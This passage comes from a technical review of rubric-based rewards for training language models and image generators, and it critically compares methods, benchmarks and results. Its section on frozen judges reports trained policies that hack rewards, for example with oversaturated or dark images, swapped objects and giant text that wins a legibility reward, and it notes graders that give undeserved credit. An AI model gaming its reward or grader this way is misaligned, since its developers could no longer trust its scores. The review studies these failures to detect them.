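A developer therefore needs a test that keeps the same prompts, criteria and grader throughout, with a grader that plays no part in training. If scores on this test fall while the training reward rises, the revised criteria may have drifted from the original intent. Rezaei and colleagues used human-written rubrics for such a test. Li and colleagues compared CARE's checkpoints with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which had no role in training, and the checkpoints' win rate rose from 16% to 69% over 300 steps.

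*RARE* applies the same idea to a single revision. The researchers continued training from the same checkpoint with the old rubric in one run and the revised rubric in another, then scored both runs with the same fixed metrics. Averaged over three styles of script, the run with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. Because both runs had the same starting point and training time, this difference is better evidence that the revision helped than a rising reward would be.

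If the fixed test uses only the original criteria, it will miss some changes in the policy. For example, it wouldn't give a policy credit for learning the safe dose of paracetamol, so the developer also needs rubric-free judgements and people to read some of the answers. The developer also must not use the test to revise the criteria. MetaRubric uses its held-out answers to decide which revisions to accept, so those answers are no longer an independent check on the result.

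## Using rubric rewards for image generation and editing

A request for an image usually has no single correct answer. Thousands of different images could show a small green dinosaur roaring at a golden dog, and a program can check only a few of their features, such as the number of dogs. Developers have therefore mostly trained image generators with reward models such as HPSv3, which gives each image a single score. The researchers who built HPSv3 also released HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million human comparisons.

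*Auto-Rubric as Reward*, published in May 2026, uses written criteria instead. Its method, ARR, needs about 100 labelled image pairs and keeps the rubric fixed throughout training. The judge is a vision-language model, which reads both images and text.

### One rubric from 100 pairs

ARR adapts Auto-Rubric, the text method that needed 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a model reads the prompt, both images and the label, then writes five candidate rubrics that explain the preference. A separate model call checks whether a model using each rubric picks the labelled winner. If it doesn't, the rubric is revised up to five times before being discarded. About 87% of the rubrics pass without revision and fewer than 4% never pass, but agreement with the label is weak evidence that the criteria are sound.

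The pairs come from ShareGPT-4o-Image, which the paper describes as a collection of samples that GPT-4o generated. The paper doesn't explain who or what chose the better image in each pair.

Finally, a model merges the surviving rubrics into one list for generating images and another for editing them, and ARR reuses each list for every prompt. These lists are general rubrics. The paper calls its rubrics prompt-specific, but only the candidates are. The printed list for image generation has ten themes with four tips each, on subjects such as building facades, shadows, anatomy, legible text and colour harmony. The tips on facades are irrelevant to the dinosaur. None of the themes covers whether the image contains the objects in the prompt, in the right numbers and colours. The judge also reads the prompt, so it can still take these into account.

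The judge compares two images using the whole list of criteria and names the better one, with a written reason. It doesn't return a verdict on each criterion, and its instructions forbid ties.

### How much the rubric helps the judge

These are the judges' accuracies on human preferences from HPDv3, in per cent:

| Judge | No rubric | ARR rubric | ARR with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 | 70.2 | 85.0 |
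| GPT-5 | 72.4 | 76.1 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 78.3 | 90.8 |

HPSv3 scores 76.9% on the same test, so Gemini with the rubric is only slightly better. The difference is much larger on MMRB2, a newer benchmark with 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for image generation. HPSv3 scores 60.2% there, while Gemini scores 75.1% without the rubric and 78.9% with it.

In the last column, the instructions also include examples of human preferences, with reasons. These examples help far more than the rubric alone, but they come from each benchmark's own training data, so they also show the judge what that benchmark's labellers tend to like.

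Each figure in the table averages two tests, one for each order of the images, because the order strongly affects the judges' choices. Without a rubric, Gemini chose the preferred image 91.7% of the time in the benchmark's original order, but only 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the images. The order must have changed its verdict on at least 30.2% of the pairs. The ARR rubric reduced this gap only to 27.8 points, while the human examples reduced it to 8.9. The other two judges showed much the same pattern.

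Position bias does less harm in training than you would expect from these numbers. The policy makes both images, so if their order is random, the better one is equally likely to be in either position. The bias then adds noise that slows learning, but the policy can't exploit it. A developer could also judge each pair in both orders and skip the pairs with contradictory verdicts, but this takes twice as many judgements.

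More candidate rubrics per pair would probably have made the judge more accurate. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 69.8% with one candidate, 70.2% with the default five and 74.4% with 20. The researchers chose five to save computation, but they build the rubric only once, so 20 looks like the better choice.

A rubric can also help a judge that didn't write it. In a separate run, Gemini scored 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one from Qwen3-VL-8B and 79.2% with its own. The paper reports that the smaller model's rubric produced more than half the gain of Gemini's own, but by these figures it produced just under half.

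### Training with one comparison per prompt

The researchers used this judge to train FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so each step corresponds to a token in a language model.

In the training method, Rubric Policy Optimization (RPO), the policy makes two images for each prompt and the frozen judge compares them once. The winner gets an advantage of +1.0 and the loser gets −0.1. Each image's advantage applies to all of its denoising steps. RPO keeps GRPO's clipping and drift penalty.

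We can split the two values into a shared part and a difference:

$$A_{\text{winner}} = 0.45 + 0.55, \qquad A_{\text{loser}} = 0.45 - 0.55$$

Probabilities must add up to one, so an equal push on every image cancels out on average, leaving ±0.55. This makes RPO similar to GRPO with groups of two, where the better image always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between them.

The winner of a comparison gets the same reward even if both images are poor. Suppose a prompt asks for three cats and the policy draws three only 10% of the time. In 81% of pairs, both images have the wrong number. The judge still has to pick one, perhaps for its lighting, and that image earns as much as a correct image that beats a wrong one. Another 18% of pairs contain one correct image and one wrong one. The correct image should usually win those comparisons, so the policy can learn to draw three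 cats, but most of its updates will reward other differences between images. With a yes-or-no criterion for the number of cats, two wrong images would get equal rewards and GRPO would make no update. Allowing ties would have a similar effect in RPO.

### What the rubric adds to training

The researchers also trained FLUX.1-dev with the same judges but no rubric, and this comparison shows how much of the gain comes from the rubric. GenEval uses an object detector to check for the right objects and attributes, and DPG-Bench uses questions to check images made from paragraph-length prompts. TIIF and UniGenBench++ test how closely images follow instructions, here with short prompts.

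| Judge used in training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.66 | 83.84 | 71.09 | 60.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no rubric | 0.72 | 84.67 | 73.81 | 63.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rubric | 0.74 | 85.03 | 74.92 | 64.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no rubric | 0.77 | 85.02 | 75.69 | 64.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rubric | 0.80 | 85.76 | 76.85 | 65.89 |

With Gemini as the judge, the GenEval score rises from 0.66 to 0.77 without a rubric and to 0.80 with one. The rubric accounts for about a fifth of the total gain on GenEval, TIIF and UniGenBench++, and nearly two fifths on DPG-Bench. Gemini without a rubric also matches or beats Qwen3-VL-8B with one on all four tests, so a developer who can afford a stronger judge should try that before adding a rubric.

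The rubric helped more with BAGEL, another image generator. Training raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.87 without the rubric and to 0.92 with it. The gains for image editing were small. On GEdit-Bench, which is scored out of ten, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 rose from 7.54 to 7.79 without the rubric and to 7.85 with it. The paper gives one figure for each trained model, so it is hard to know how much these scores would vary between runs.

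GenEval is also now a weak measure of progress. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that the original GenEval agreed well with human judgement when it was released but is off by as much as 17.7% for current models. The smaller gains on the other three tests are a useful check on the GenEval results.

### Whether a frozen judge prevents reward hacking

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* rates its method's risk of reward hacking as low because the judge is frozen and the criteria are explicit. The paper doesn't report an experiment that measures hacking, and other work shows that freezing the judge isn't enough to prevent it.

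In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with frozen reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, they became unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising. The researchers blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between similar images.

They avoided these faults by having a model compare every pair among eight images without a rubric, and rewarding each image by its share of wins. The score on UniGenBench, an earlier version of UniGenBench++, rose from 61.30 to 69.46, compared with 63.62 for UnifiedReward. This gain is larger than ARR's, although the training prompts came from the same pipeline as the test prompts. Some of ARR's resistance to hacking may therefore come from comparing images in pairs, which doesn't require a rubric.

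Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested a frozen judge more directly. Their generator can also interpret images, so they used a frozen copy of it to score how well its outputs matched the prompt. The judge's scores rose during training, but the generator's GenEval score fell by 7.6 points and its DPG-Bench score by 3.0. The judge's correlation with a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The images still looked coherent, but a white truck had become a van, and a cat that should have faced the window now faced the viewer. When the judge shared the generator's changing weights, the GenEval score fell by 9.4 points, so freezing the judge prevented only part of the damage.

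ARR's judge may be harder to fool because it is a separate and much stronger model that compares two images, but a policy can still learn which mistakes a fixed judge overlooks. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic artefacts that earned high scores under every kind of reward it examined, whether for beauty or for matching the prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of gigantic text that satisfies a reward for legible writing. ARR's printed rubric has a theme on artefacts, which might catch some of these faults but would be less likely to catch the missing truck.

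### Learning a weighted list by regression

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also uses one list of criteria for every prompt, but learns a weight for each criterion. Starting from 256 pairs of images, Gemini 3 Flash explains why the preferred image is better and turns its reasons into candidate criteria. Qwen3-VL-8B then judges whether each image meets each criterion, and the method records the probability the model gives to "yes".

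Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels. For pair *i* and criterion *j*, let Δ be the first image's probability of "yes" minus the second's. Let *z* be 1 if the label favours the first image and −1 if it favours the second. The method chooses the weights that minimise

$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j| + \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-z_i \sum_j w_j \Delta_{ij}}\right)$$

The first term is the L1 penalty, which adds λ for each unit of weight. The second term is small when the weighted differences agree with the labels. If giving a criterion weight would reduce the second term by less than it increases the penalty, its weight stays at exactly zero and the criterion drops out of the list. A near-copy of a criterion already on the list tends to drop out because it adds little information.

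The paper sets λ to 1, which is a weak penalty. When all the weights are zero, increasing a criterion's weight reduces the second term at a rate equal to half the sum of the differences in favour of the preferred images. A criterion is therefore worth adding if that sum exceeds 2. Over 256 pairs, that is an average difference of only 0.8 percentage points, though the required difference rises as other criteria enter the list.

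The method keeps up to 20 criteria with positive weights. It then finds pairs that the list ranks wrongly, asks Gemini what the list missed, and repeats the process for ten rounds. On MMRB2, an unweighted list from an earlier method scored 59.1% and the finished list scored 62.5%. Selecting and weighting the criteria by regression accounted for only 1.0 point of the 3.4-point gain. Most of the rest came from learning from the wrongly ranked pairs and starting with more varied prompts.

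The learned weights show which qualities are preferred in the labels. In one list learned from HPDv3, realistic and sophisticated lighting has the highest weight, 1.52, while including every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Another criterion, weighted 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere ahead of correct text and object counts when one image looks much better.

Suppose a prompt asks for a chef's hat behind a snowball, and one of two images has better lighting but no snowball. Its probability of "yes" is 0.9 for lighting and 0.2 for including every object, while the other image's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. The incomplete image gains 0.46 on lighting and loses 0.30 on objects, so it wins on these two criteria combined, which is the usual problem with weighted sums.

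Kao and colleagues used this kind of reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training with criteria learned from HPDv3 raised the model's score on short TIIF prompts from 65.3 to 71.6, while training with HPSv3 as the reward raised it to 68.8. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, the learned criteria raised the score from 61.0 to 62.7, while HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8. In one example, training with HPSv3 added a person to the picture of the hat and snowball.

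Thirty people also chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and picked the AutoRubric-T2I version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error of about four points assumes that all 600 votes are independent, but they cover only 20 prompts, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

### Writing criteria for each instruction

*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to write a new rubric for each comparison of two images. The judge sees both images before it writes the rubric, so it can tailor the criteria to them. Each rubric has three or four criteria on average, with weights that add up to 1 and a description of each score from 0 to 4. The judge then scores both images on every criterion and adds up the weighted scores.

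The training data consists of 31,835 labelled pairs for image generation and 30,695 for editing. Gemini 3.1 Pro saw each label and wrote a matching rubric with scores, and the researchers discarded examples whose totals contradicted the label. The judge first learned to imitate these examples. It then practised scoring with Gemini's rubrics, using GRPO and a separate reward for each criterion:

$$\phi\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{judge}} - \Delta_{\text{Gemini}}|}{8}\right)$$

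Here Δ is the gap between the two images' scores. The factor φ is 1 if the judge and Gemini score the same image higher, 0.6 if only one of them gives a tie, and 0.1 if they score different images higher. Suppose Gemini scores the first image two points higher. A judge that scores it one point higher gets 0.875, and a judge that scores it one point lower gets 0.0625. The reward is the weighted sum of these values over all the criteria. Training on this reward makes the judge's scores more like Gemini's, including where Gemini is wrong.

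For image generation, the 9-billion-parameter version of RubricRM scored 66.9% on MMRB2 before training, 70.3% after imitation and 72.0% after GRPO. For editing, its score rose from 64.4% to 75.4%, slightly above Gemini's 74.9%. The main ablation doesn't include a judge trained on the same labels without rubrics, so it can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of the 30,000 labels. Kan and colleagues evaluated RubricRM as a judge and didn't use it to train an image generator.

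### Data and results on the same benchmark

All three papers report accuracy on the image-generation part of MMRB2:

| Method | Labelled pairs | Judge | Without rubric (%) | With rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | About 100 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 256 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| RubricRM | 31,835 | Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| ARR | About 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 78.9 |

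With the same judge, ARR and AutoRubric-T2I score about the same, given a sampling error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 pairs. RubricRM scores higher than either, but it started from a better model. It gained 5.1 points, the same as ARR did with Qwen3-VL-8B, but ARR used about 1/300 as many labels.

The label counts leave out some of the supervision. AutoRubric-T2I uses an existing reward model to choose its 256 pairs. It also uses further labelled pairs to decide which round's rubric list to keep, roughly 50 to 100 of them judging by the paper's count of model calls.

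HPDv3 is less suitable for comparing the methods because Qwen3-VL-8B without a rubric scores 67.2% in the ARR paper and 60.4% in the AutoRubric-T2I paper, and the two papers give different sizes for the test set. The training results don't show which method is better either, because the generators differ. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, ARR gained less than AutoRubric-T2I on short TIIF prompts (3.8 points against 6.3) but more on short UniGenBench++ prompts (3.2 against 1.7).

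The difference in the amount of grading is clearer. RPO calls the judge once for each pair of images, while AutoRubric-T2I calls it 20 times for each image. AutoRubric-T2I generates 24 images per prompt, so it makes 480 calls each time it uses a prompt.

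## Measuring how rubric quality changes the trained model

Most tests of a rubric measure how well a grader using it ranks existing answers. But a training rubric's value depends on how good the policy becomes, and a rubric that ranks existing answers well can still have a gap that the policy learns to exploit later.

### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of the rubrics, a researcher has to train copies of the same policy and change only the rubrics, keeping the prompts, grader, aggregation rule and training settings the same. Settings tuned for one set of rubrics could favour that set. The researcher should also repeat each run, because two runs with identical rubrics can end with different scores.

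The final test also has to be independent of the training rubrics and grader, or it may share their faults. Good choices include questions with known answers and comparisons by people who haven't seen the rubrics.

### Rubrics against a single score

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a direct score, a rating from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave each answer without a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on medical or science prompts. The best rubric version achieved a relative improvement over the direct score of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. It only slightly outperformed a second alternative, in which the grader rated answers against a reference answer.

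The GPQA result is more independent than the HealthBench result because each GPQA question has a correct option. The researchers tested each policy ten times with the options in different orders. The error bars cover variation between these tests but not between training runs. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, so some of the 31% may come from exploiting its errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this grader gives policies a lot of undeserved credit.

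In a further experiment with synthetic medical rubrics, they varied the training grader. These are the trained policies' scores, in per cent:

| Training grader | With rubric | Direct score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |

The gain from the rubric averaged about two points but ranged from 0.1 to 4.7. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help smaller graders approach the quality of larger ones. The 7B grader's result fits that conclusion, but the 14B grader gained almost nothing.

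### Where the criteria come from

Gunjal and colleagues also compared generated rubrics with HealthBench's human-written ones. They trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct score | 23.9 |
| Score against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0 |
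| Rubric generated with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

The weakest rubric version and the reference-based score gave practically equal results (32.0 and 31.7), although the paper describes the rubric as significantly better. In this comparison, a developer who already has reference answers would gain almost nothing from a rubric that ignores them, but about four points from one based on them. A developer without reference answers would still gain eight points by using a rubric instead of the direct score.

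The 1.1-point lead of generated rubrics over human ones is also too small to mean much. In another of the paper's experiments, a very similar set-up, where o3-mini also wrote rubrics from reference answers, scored 37.2.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the eight-point gain came from knowledge that o3-mini put into the criteria and GPT-4o-mini lacked as a grader. Six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the policies trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1 and 34.2. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the policy, led to a score of 31.9, compared with 32.4 for o3-mini's. When o3-mini was given the reference answers, the policy trained on its rubrics scored 3.5 points higher, a larger difference than the 3.1-point range across the six models.

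### Two rubric generators and one recipe

*Rubricon* has the best-controlled comparison of two methods for generating rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with those from Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), and kept everything else the same. They chose the training settings in an earlier run on the physicians' rubrics, so the settings shouldn't favour either method.

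Three graders then applied the physicians' criteria to the trained policies' answers to 500 other prompts:

| Final grader | RRD | Rubricon | Difference and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7077 | 0.7392 | 0.0315 ± 0.0057 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.6482 | 0.6753 | 0.0271 ± 0.0052 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5357 | 0.5710 | 0.0353 ± 0.0059 |

Gemini also graded the training answers, but the other two graders weren't used in training. Their scores show similar differences, so Rubricon's lead doesn't seem to come from exploiting Gemini's errors. Each difference is more than five times its standard error, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain it. But the standard errors don't measure how much the results would change if training were repeated. Rubricon led at every checkpoint, which is reassuring, although checkpoints from the same run aren't independent.

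Rubric quality had a modest effect compared with training itself. The policy trained with Rubricon scored 20.5% higher than the starting model, which implies a starting score of about 0.61 with Gemini as the grader. Training therefore raised the score by about 0.09 with RRD's rubrics and about 0.13 with Rubricon's, so the better rubrics made the gain about a third larger.

Both generators received expert-written example answers, which many developers won't have. Every comparison the researchers report also uses the physicians' rubrics, so they could have missed a reversal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found.

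### Small policies trained on everyday prompts

*Rubrics on Trial* tests its rubrics on three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with GRPO on about 2,000 prompts from WildChat, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. Yang and colleagues used almost the same set-up for RubricArmor. In both papers, GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with a reference model's. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval after an adjustment for length, in per cent:

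| Paper and policy | Untrained | One-step rubrics | Chasing the Tail | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics on Trial*, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.71 | 18.77 | 19.43 | 20.56 |
| *Rubrics on Trial*, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.08 | 31.86 | 35.73 | 38.54 |
| *Rubrics on Trial*, Qwen3-4B | 40.18 | 42.16 | 43.71 | 43.95 |
| RubricArmor, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| RubricArmor, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.93 | 30.24 | 31.89 | 33.64 |
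| RubricArmor, Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 41.90 | 42.43 |

The papers' own methods beat one-step rubrics by 0.7 to 6.7 points. Each method came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure in its own paper. Each also came first with all three policies on the two measures that adjust for length or style. If the five rubric methods compared in each paper were equally good, a given method would come first on one of these two measures with all three policies about once in 125 times. That calculation treats the policies as independent and ignores any tuning on these tests, but it suggests the improvement is real.

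Its size is much less certain, because neither paper reports error bars or repeated training runs. The two papers' scores for the same untrained models differ by up to 1.7 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a plain win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. With Qwen3-4B, *Rubrics on Trial* led RocketEval, a simpler checklist method, by only 0.09 points.

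Longer answers explain part of the larger gains. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose by 19.3 points, but by only 9.5 after adjusting for answer length. RubricArmor raised the same model's win rate by 11.9 points, or 4.7 after the adjustment.

Both papers also tested the policies on the hard part of HealthBench. Physicians wrote its criteria, and the policies' training prompts weren't specifically medical. The two methods raised the average score by 2.0 to 3.3 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 for one-step rubrics. Completeness rose by 2.7 to 5.4 points, while accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.2. Communication quality rose by at least 2.5 points for every policy, which is some evidence that the answers didn't become less clear as they became more complete.

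### Reward models that write rubrics

Liu and colleagues used the OpenRubrics generator and grader to choose between pairs of answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those choices with DPO. They compared the result with policies trained using a Skywork reward model and the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues:

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
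|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| OpenRubrics | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

OpenRubrics clearly improved the policy, but its lead over the alternatives varies by benchmark. It had the best scores on IFEval and Arena-Hard, while Skywork matched it on AlpacaEval. A program can check IFEval's formatting instructions, so the 2.2-point gain there doesn't depend on a model's judgment. On HealthBench, the policy rose from 21.6 to 23.8 with OpenRubrics, and to 22.5 and 22.7 with two other reward models.

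This comparison can't isolate the effect of the rubrics because the reward models also differ in their base models and training data. Most of the rival scores come from the paper by Viswanathan and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues ran InfoBench themselves on the checklist-trained policy, it scored 81.5 instead of 84.1, which would put it behind OpenRubrics instead of ahead.

Xu and colleagues used their generator and grader, Rubric-ARM, for both DPO and online reinforcement learning. For DPO, they discarded any pair in which the grader changed its choice when they swapped the order of the answers. In online training, the policy writes a baseline answer by choosing the most probable token at every step. It then samples other answers, and the grader compares each with the baseline in both orders, using the same rubric. A sampled answer earns half a point for each order in which it wins.

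They report consistent improvements across six policy benchmarks. As with OpenRubrics, replacing the whole reward model changes the grader as well as the rubrics, so the better policy doesn't show that the rubrics were better.

### Whether rubric scores predict policy gains

*Rubrics on Trial* and the RubricArmor paper let us check whether better rubrics lead to better policies. Both measure how often rubrics from five methods pick the better of two existing answers, then train policies with the same methods. For each policy, we compared the methods' ranking on the first test with their ranking on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard after adjustments for length and style. The average rank correlation over the 12 comparisons is 0.82.

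That agreement is partly due to each paper's own method ranking first on every measure used here. Without that method, the average correlation falls to 0.63, with individual correlations between 0 and 1. Four methods are very few for a correlation, but rubric scores seem to have some predictive value.

Rubric scores are less useful for choosing between methods that score similarly. In the RubricArmor experiments, Chasing the Tail's rubrics were more accurate than RocketEval's (74.0% against 73.0%), but RocketEval's produced the better policy on style-adjusted Arena-Hard in all three cases. They also don't predict the size of a gain. The two papers' own methods were 8.2 and 7.0 points more accurate than one-step rubrics, and the resulting policies led by 0.7 to 6.7 points on AlpacaEval.

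Another way to score a generated rubric is to measure its agreement with expert rubrics. On HealthBench, Rubricon had a higher average rank correlation with the physicians' rubrics than RRD did (0.388 versus 0.365). Training with Rubricon also produced the better policy, but this comparison covers only one pair of policies.

The human-written rubrics tested by Gunjal and colleagues are a clearer exception. The policy trained on these rubrics, which physicians wrote, scored 34.8, while the policy trained on generated rubrics scored 35.9. If agreement on each prompt determined the result, the physicians' rubrics should have had a large advantage, because they agree perfectly with themselves by definition and the final test also used physicians' criteria.

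One possible explanation is that a policy learns habits that earn rewards across thousands of prompts, such as asking for missing information or saying when to see a doctor. Mistakes found in only one rubric may then largely cancel out, while a fault repeated in many rubrics harms the trained model. A per-prompt correlation doesn't distinguish between the two. Developers might better predict the effect on training by looking for faults that recur across the dataset.

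### Other explanations for the gains

| Study | Are the rubrics the only difference? | Was the final grader separate from training? | Outcomes other than rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Only between rubric sources | No, for the main HealthBench result | Multiple-choice science questions |
| *Rubricon* | Yes | Two of three graders | None |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | Yes | A larger model from the same family | Win rates |
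| Yang and colleagues | Yes | A larger model from the same family | Win rates |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Varies by test | Formatting checks and win rates |

Using GPT-4.1 to judge policies trained with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader is better than using the same model for both, but the two may share preferences. In the ProRubric study, the measured loss of appropriateness was much smaller when the final grader came from the same family as the training grader than when the two were unrelated. None of the five studies reports having people compare the trained policies' answers.

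The policies in these five studies are all Qwen models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. A small policy can learn a lot from criteria written by a much stronger model. The same criteria might help a leading model less, because it already meets most of them. A leading model might also be better at finding gaps in the criteria.

*Rubrics on Trial* and the RubricArmor paper each use one generator model for all five rubric methods, so a stronger rubric writer can't explain the differences within either paper. But the more elaborate methods use that model many more times. In *Rubrics on Trial*, the model that proposes criteria also reads three model-written reference answers, which may account for some of the lead over one-step rubrics. A fairer baseline would have the same reference answers and use a similar amount of compute.

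### Imitating good answers instead

A developer with a strong model and a set of prompts can use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The policy then learns to reproduce sample answers token by token, without a grader. The studies disagree about how well this works.

Gunjal and colleagues got their lowest score, 20.4, when they trained the model to imitate experts' answers. The answers themselves may be the reason, since *Rubricon* reports that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on the physicians' criteria. In results that Liu and colleagues reproduce from Viswanathan and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate another model's answers lowered its IFEval score from 77.3 to 69.8 and its style-adjusted Arena-Hard score from 42.8 to 29.2.

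In the ProRubric study, however, a model trained to imitate whichever of six sample answers scored highest on the rubric did better on HealthBench than one given plain rubric training, but the imitation training lowered its score on a medical exam.

These results suggest comparing rubric rewards with a stronger baseline. The same strong model could write both the criteria and several answers to each prompt, and the policy could be trained to imitate the highest-scoring answers. If reinforcement learning on the same criteria doesn't produce a better model, its extra computation is hard to justify. Rubricon's training run went through 1,204 prompts eight times, with eight answers each time. Judging each answer on about 23 criteria comes to roughly 1.8 million verdicts. Choosing the best of six answers to each prompt would take about 170,000.
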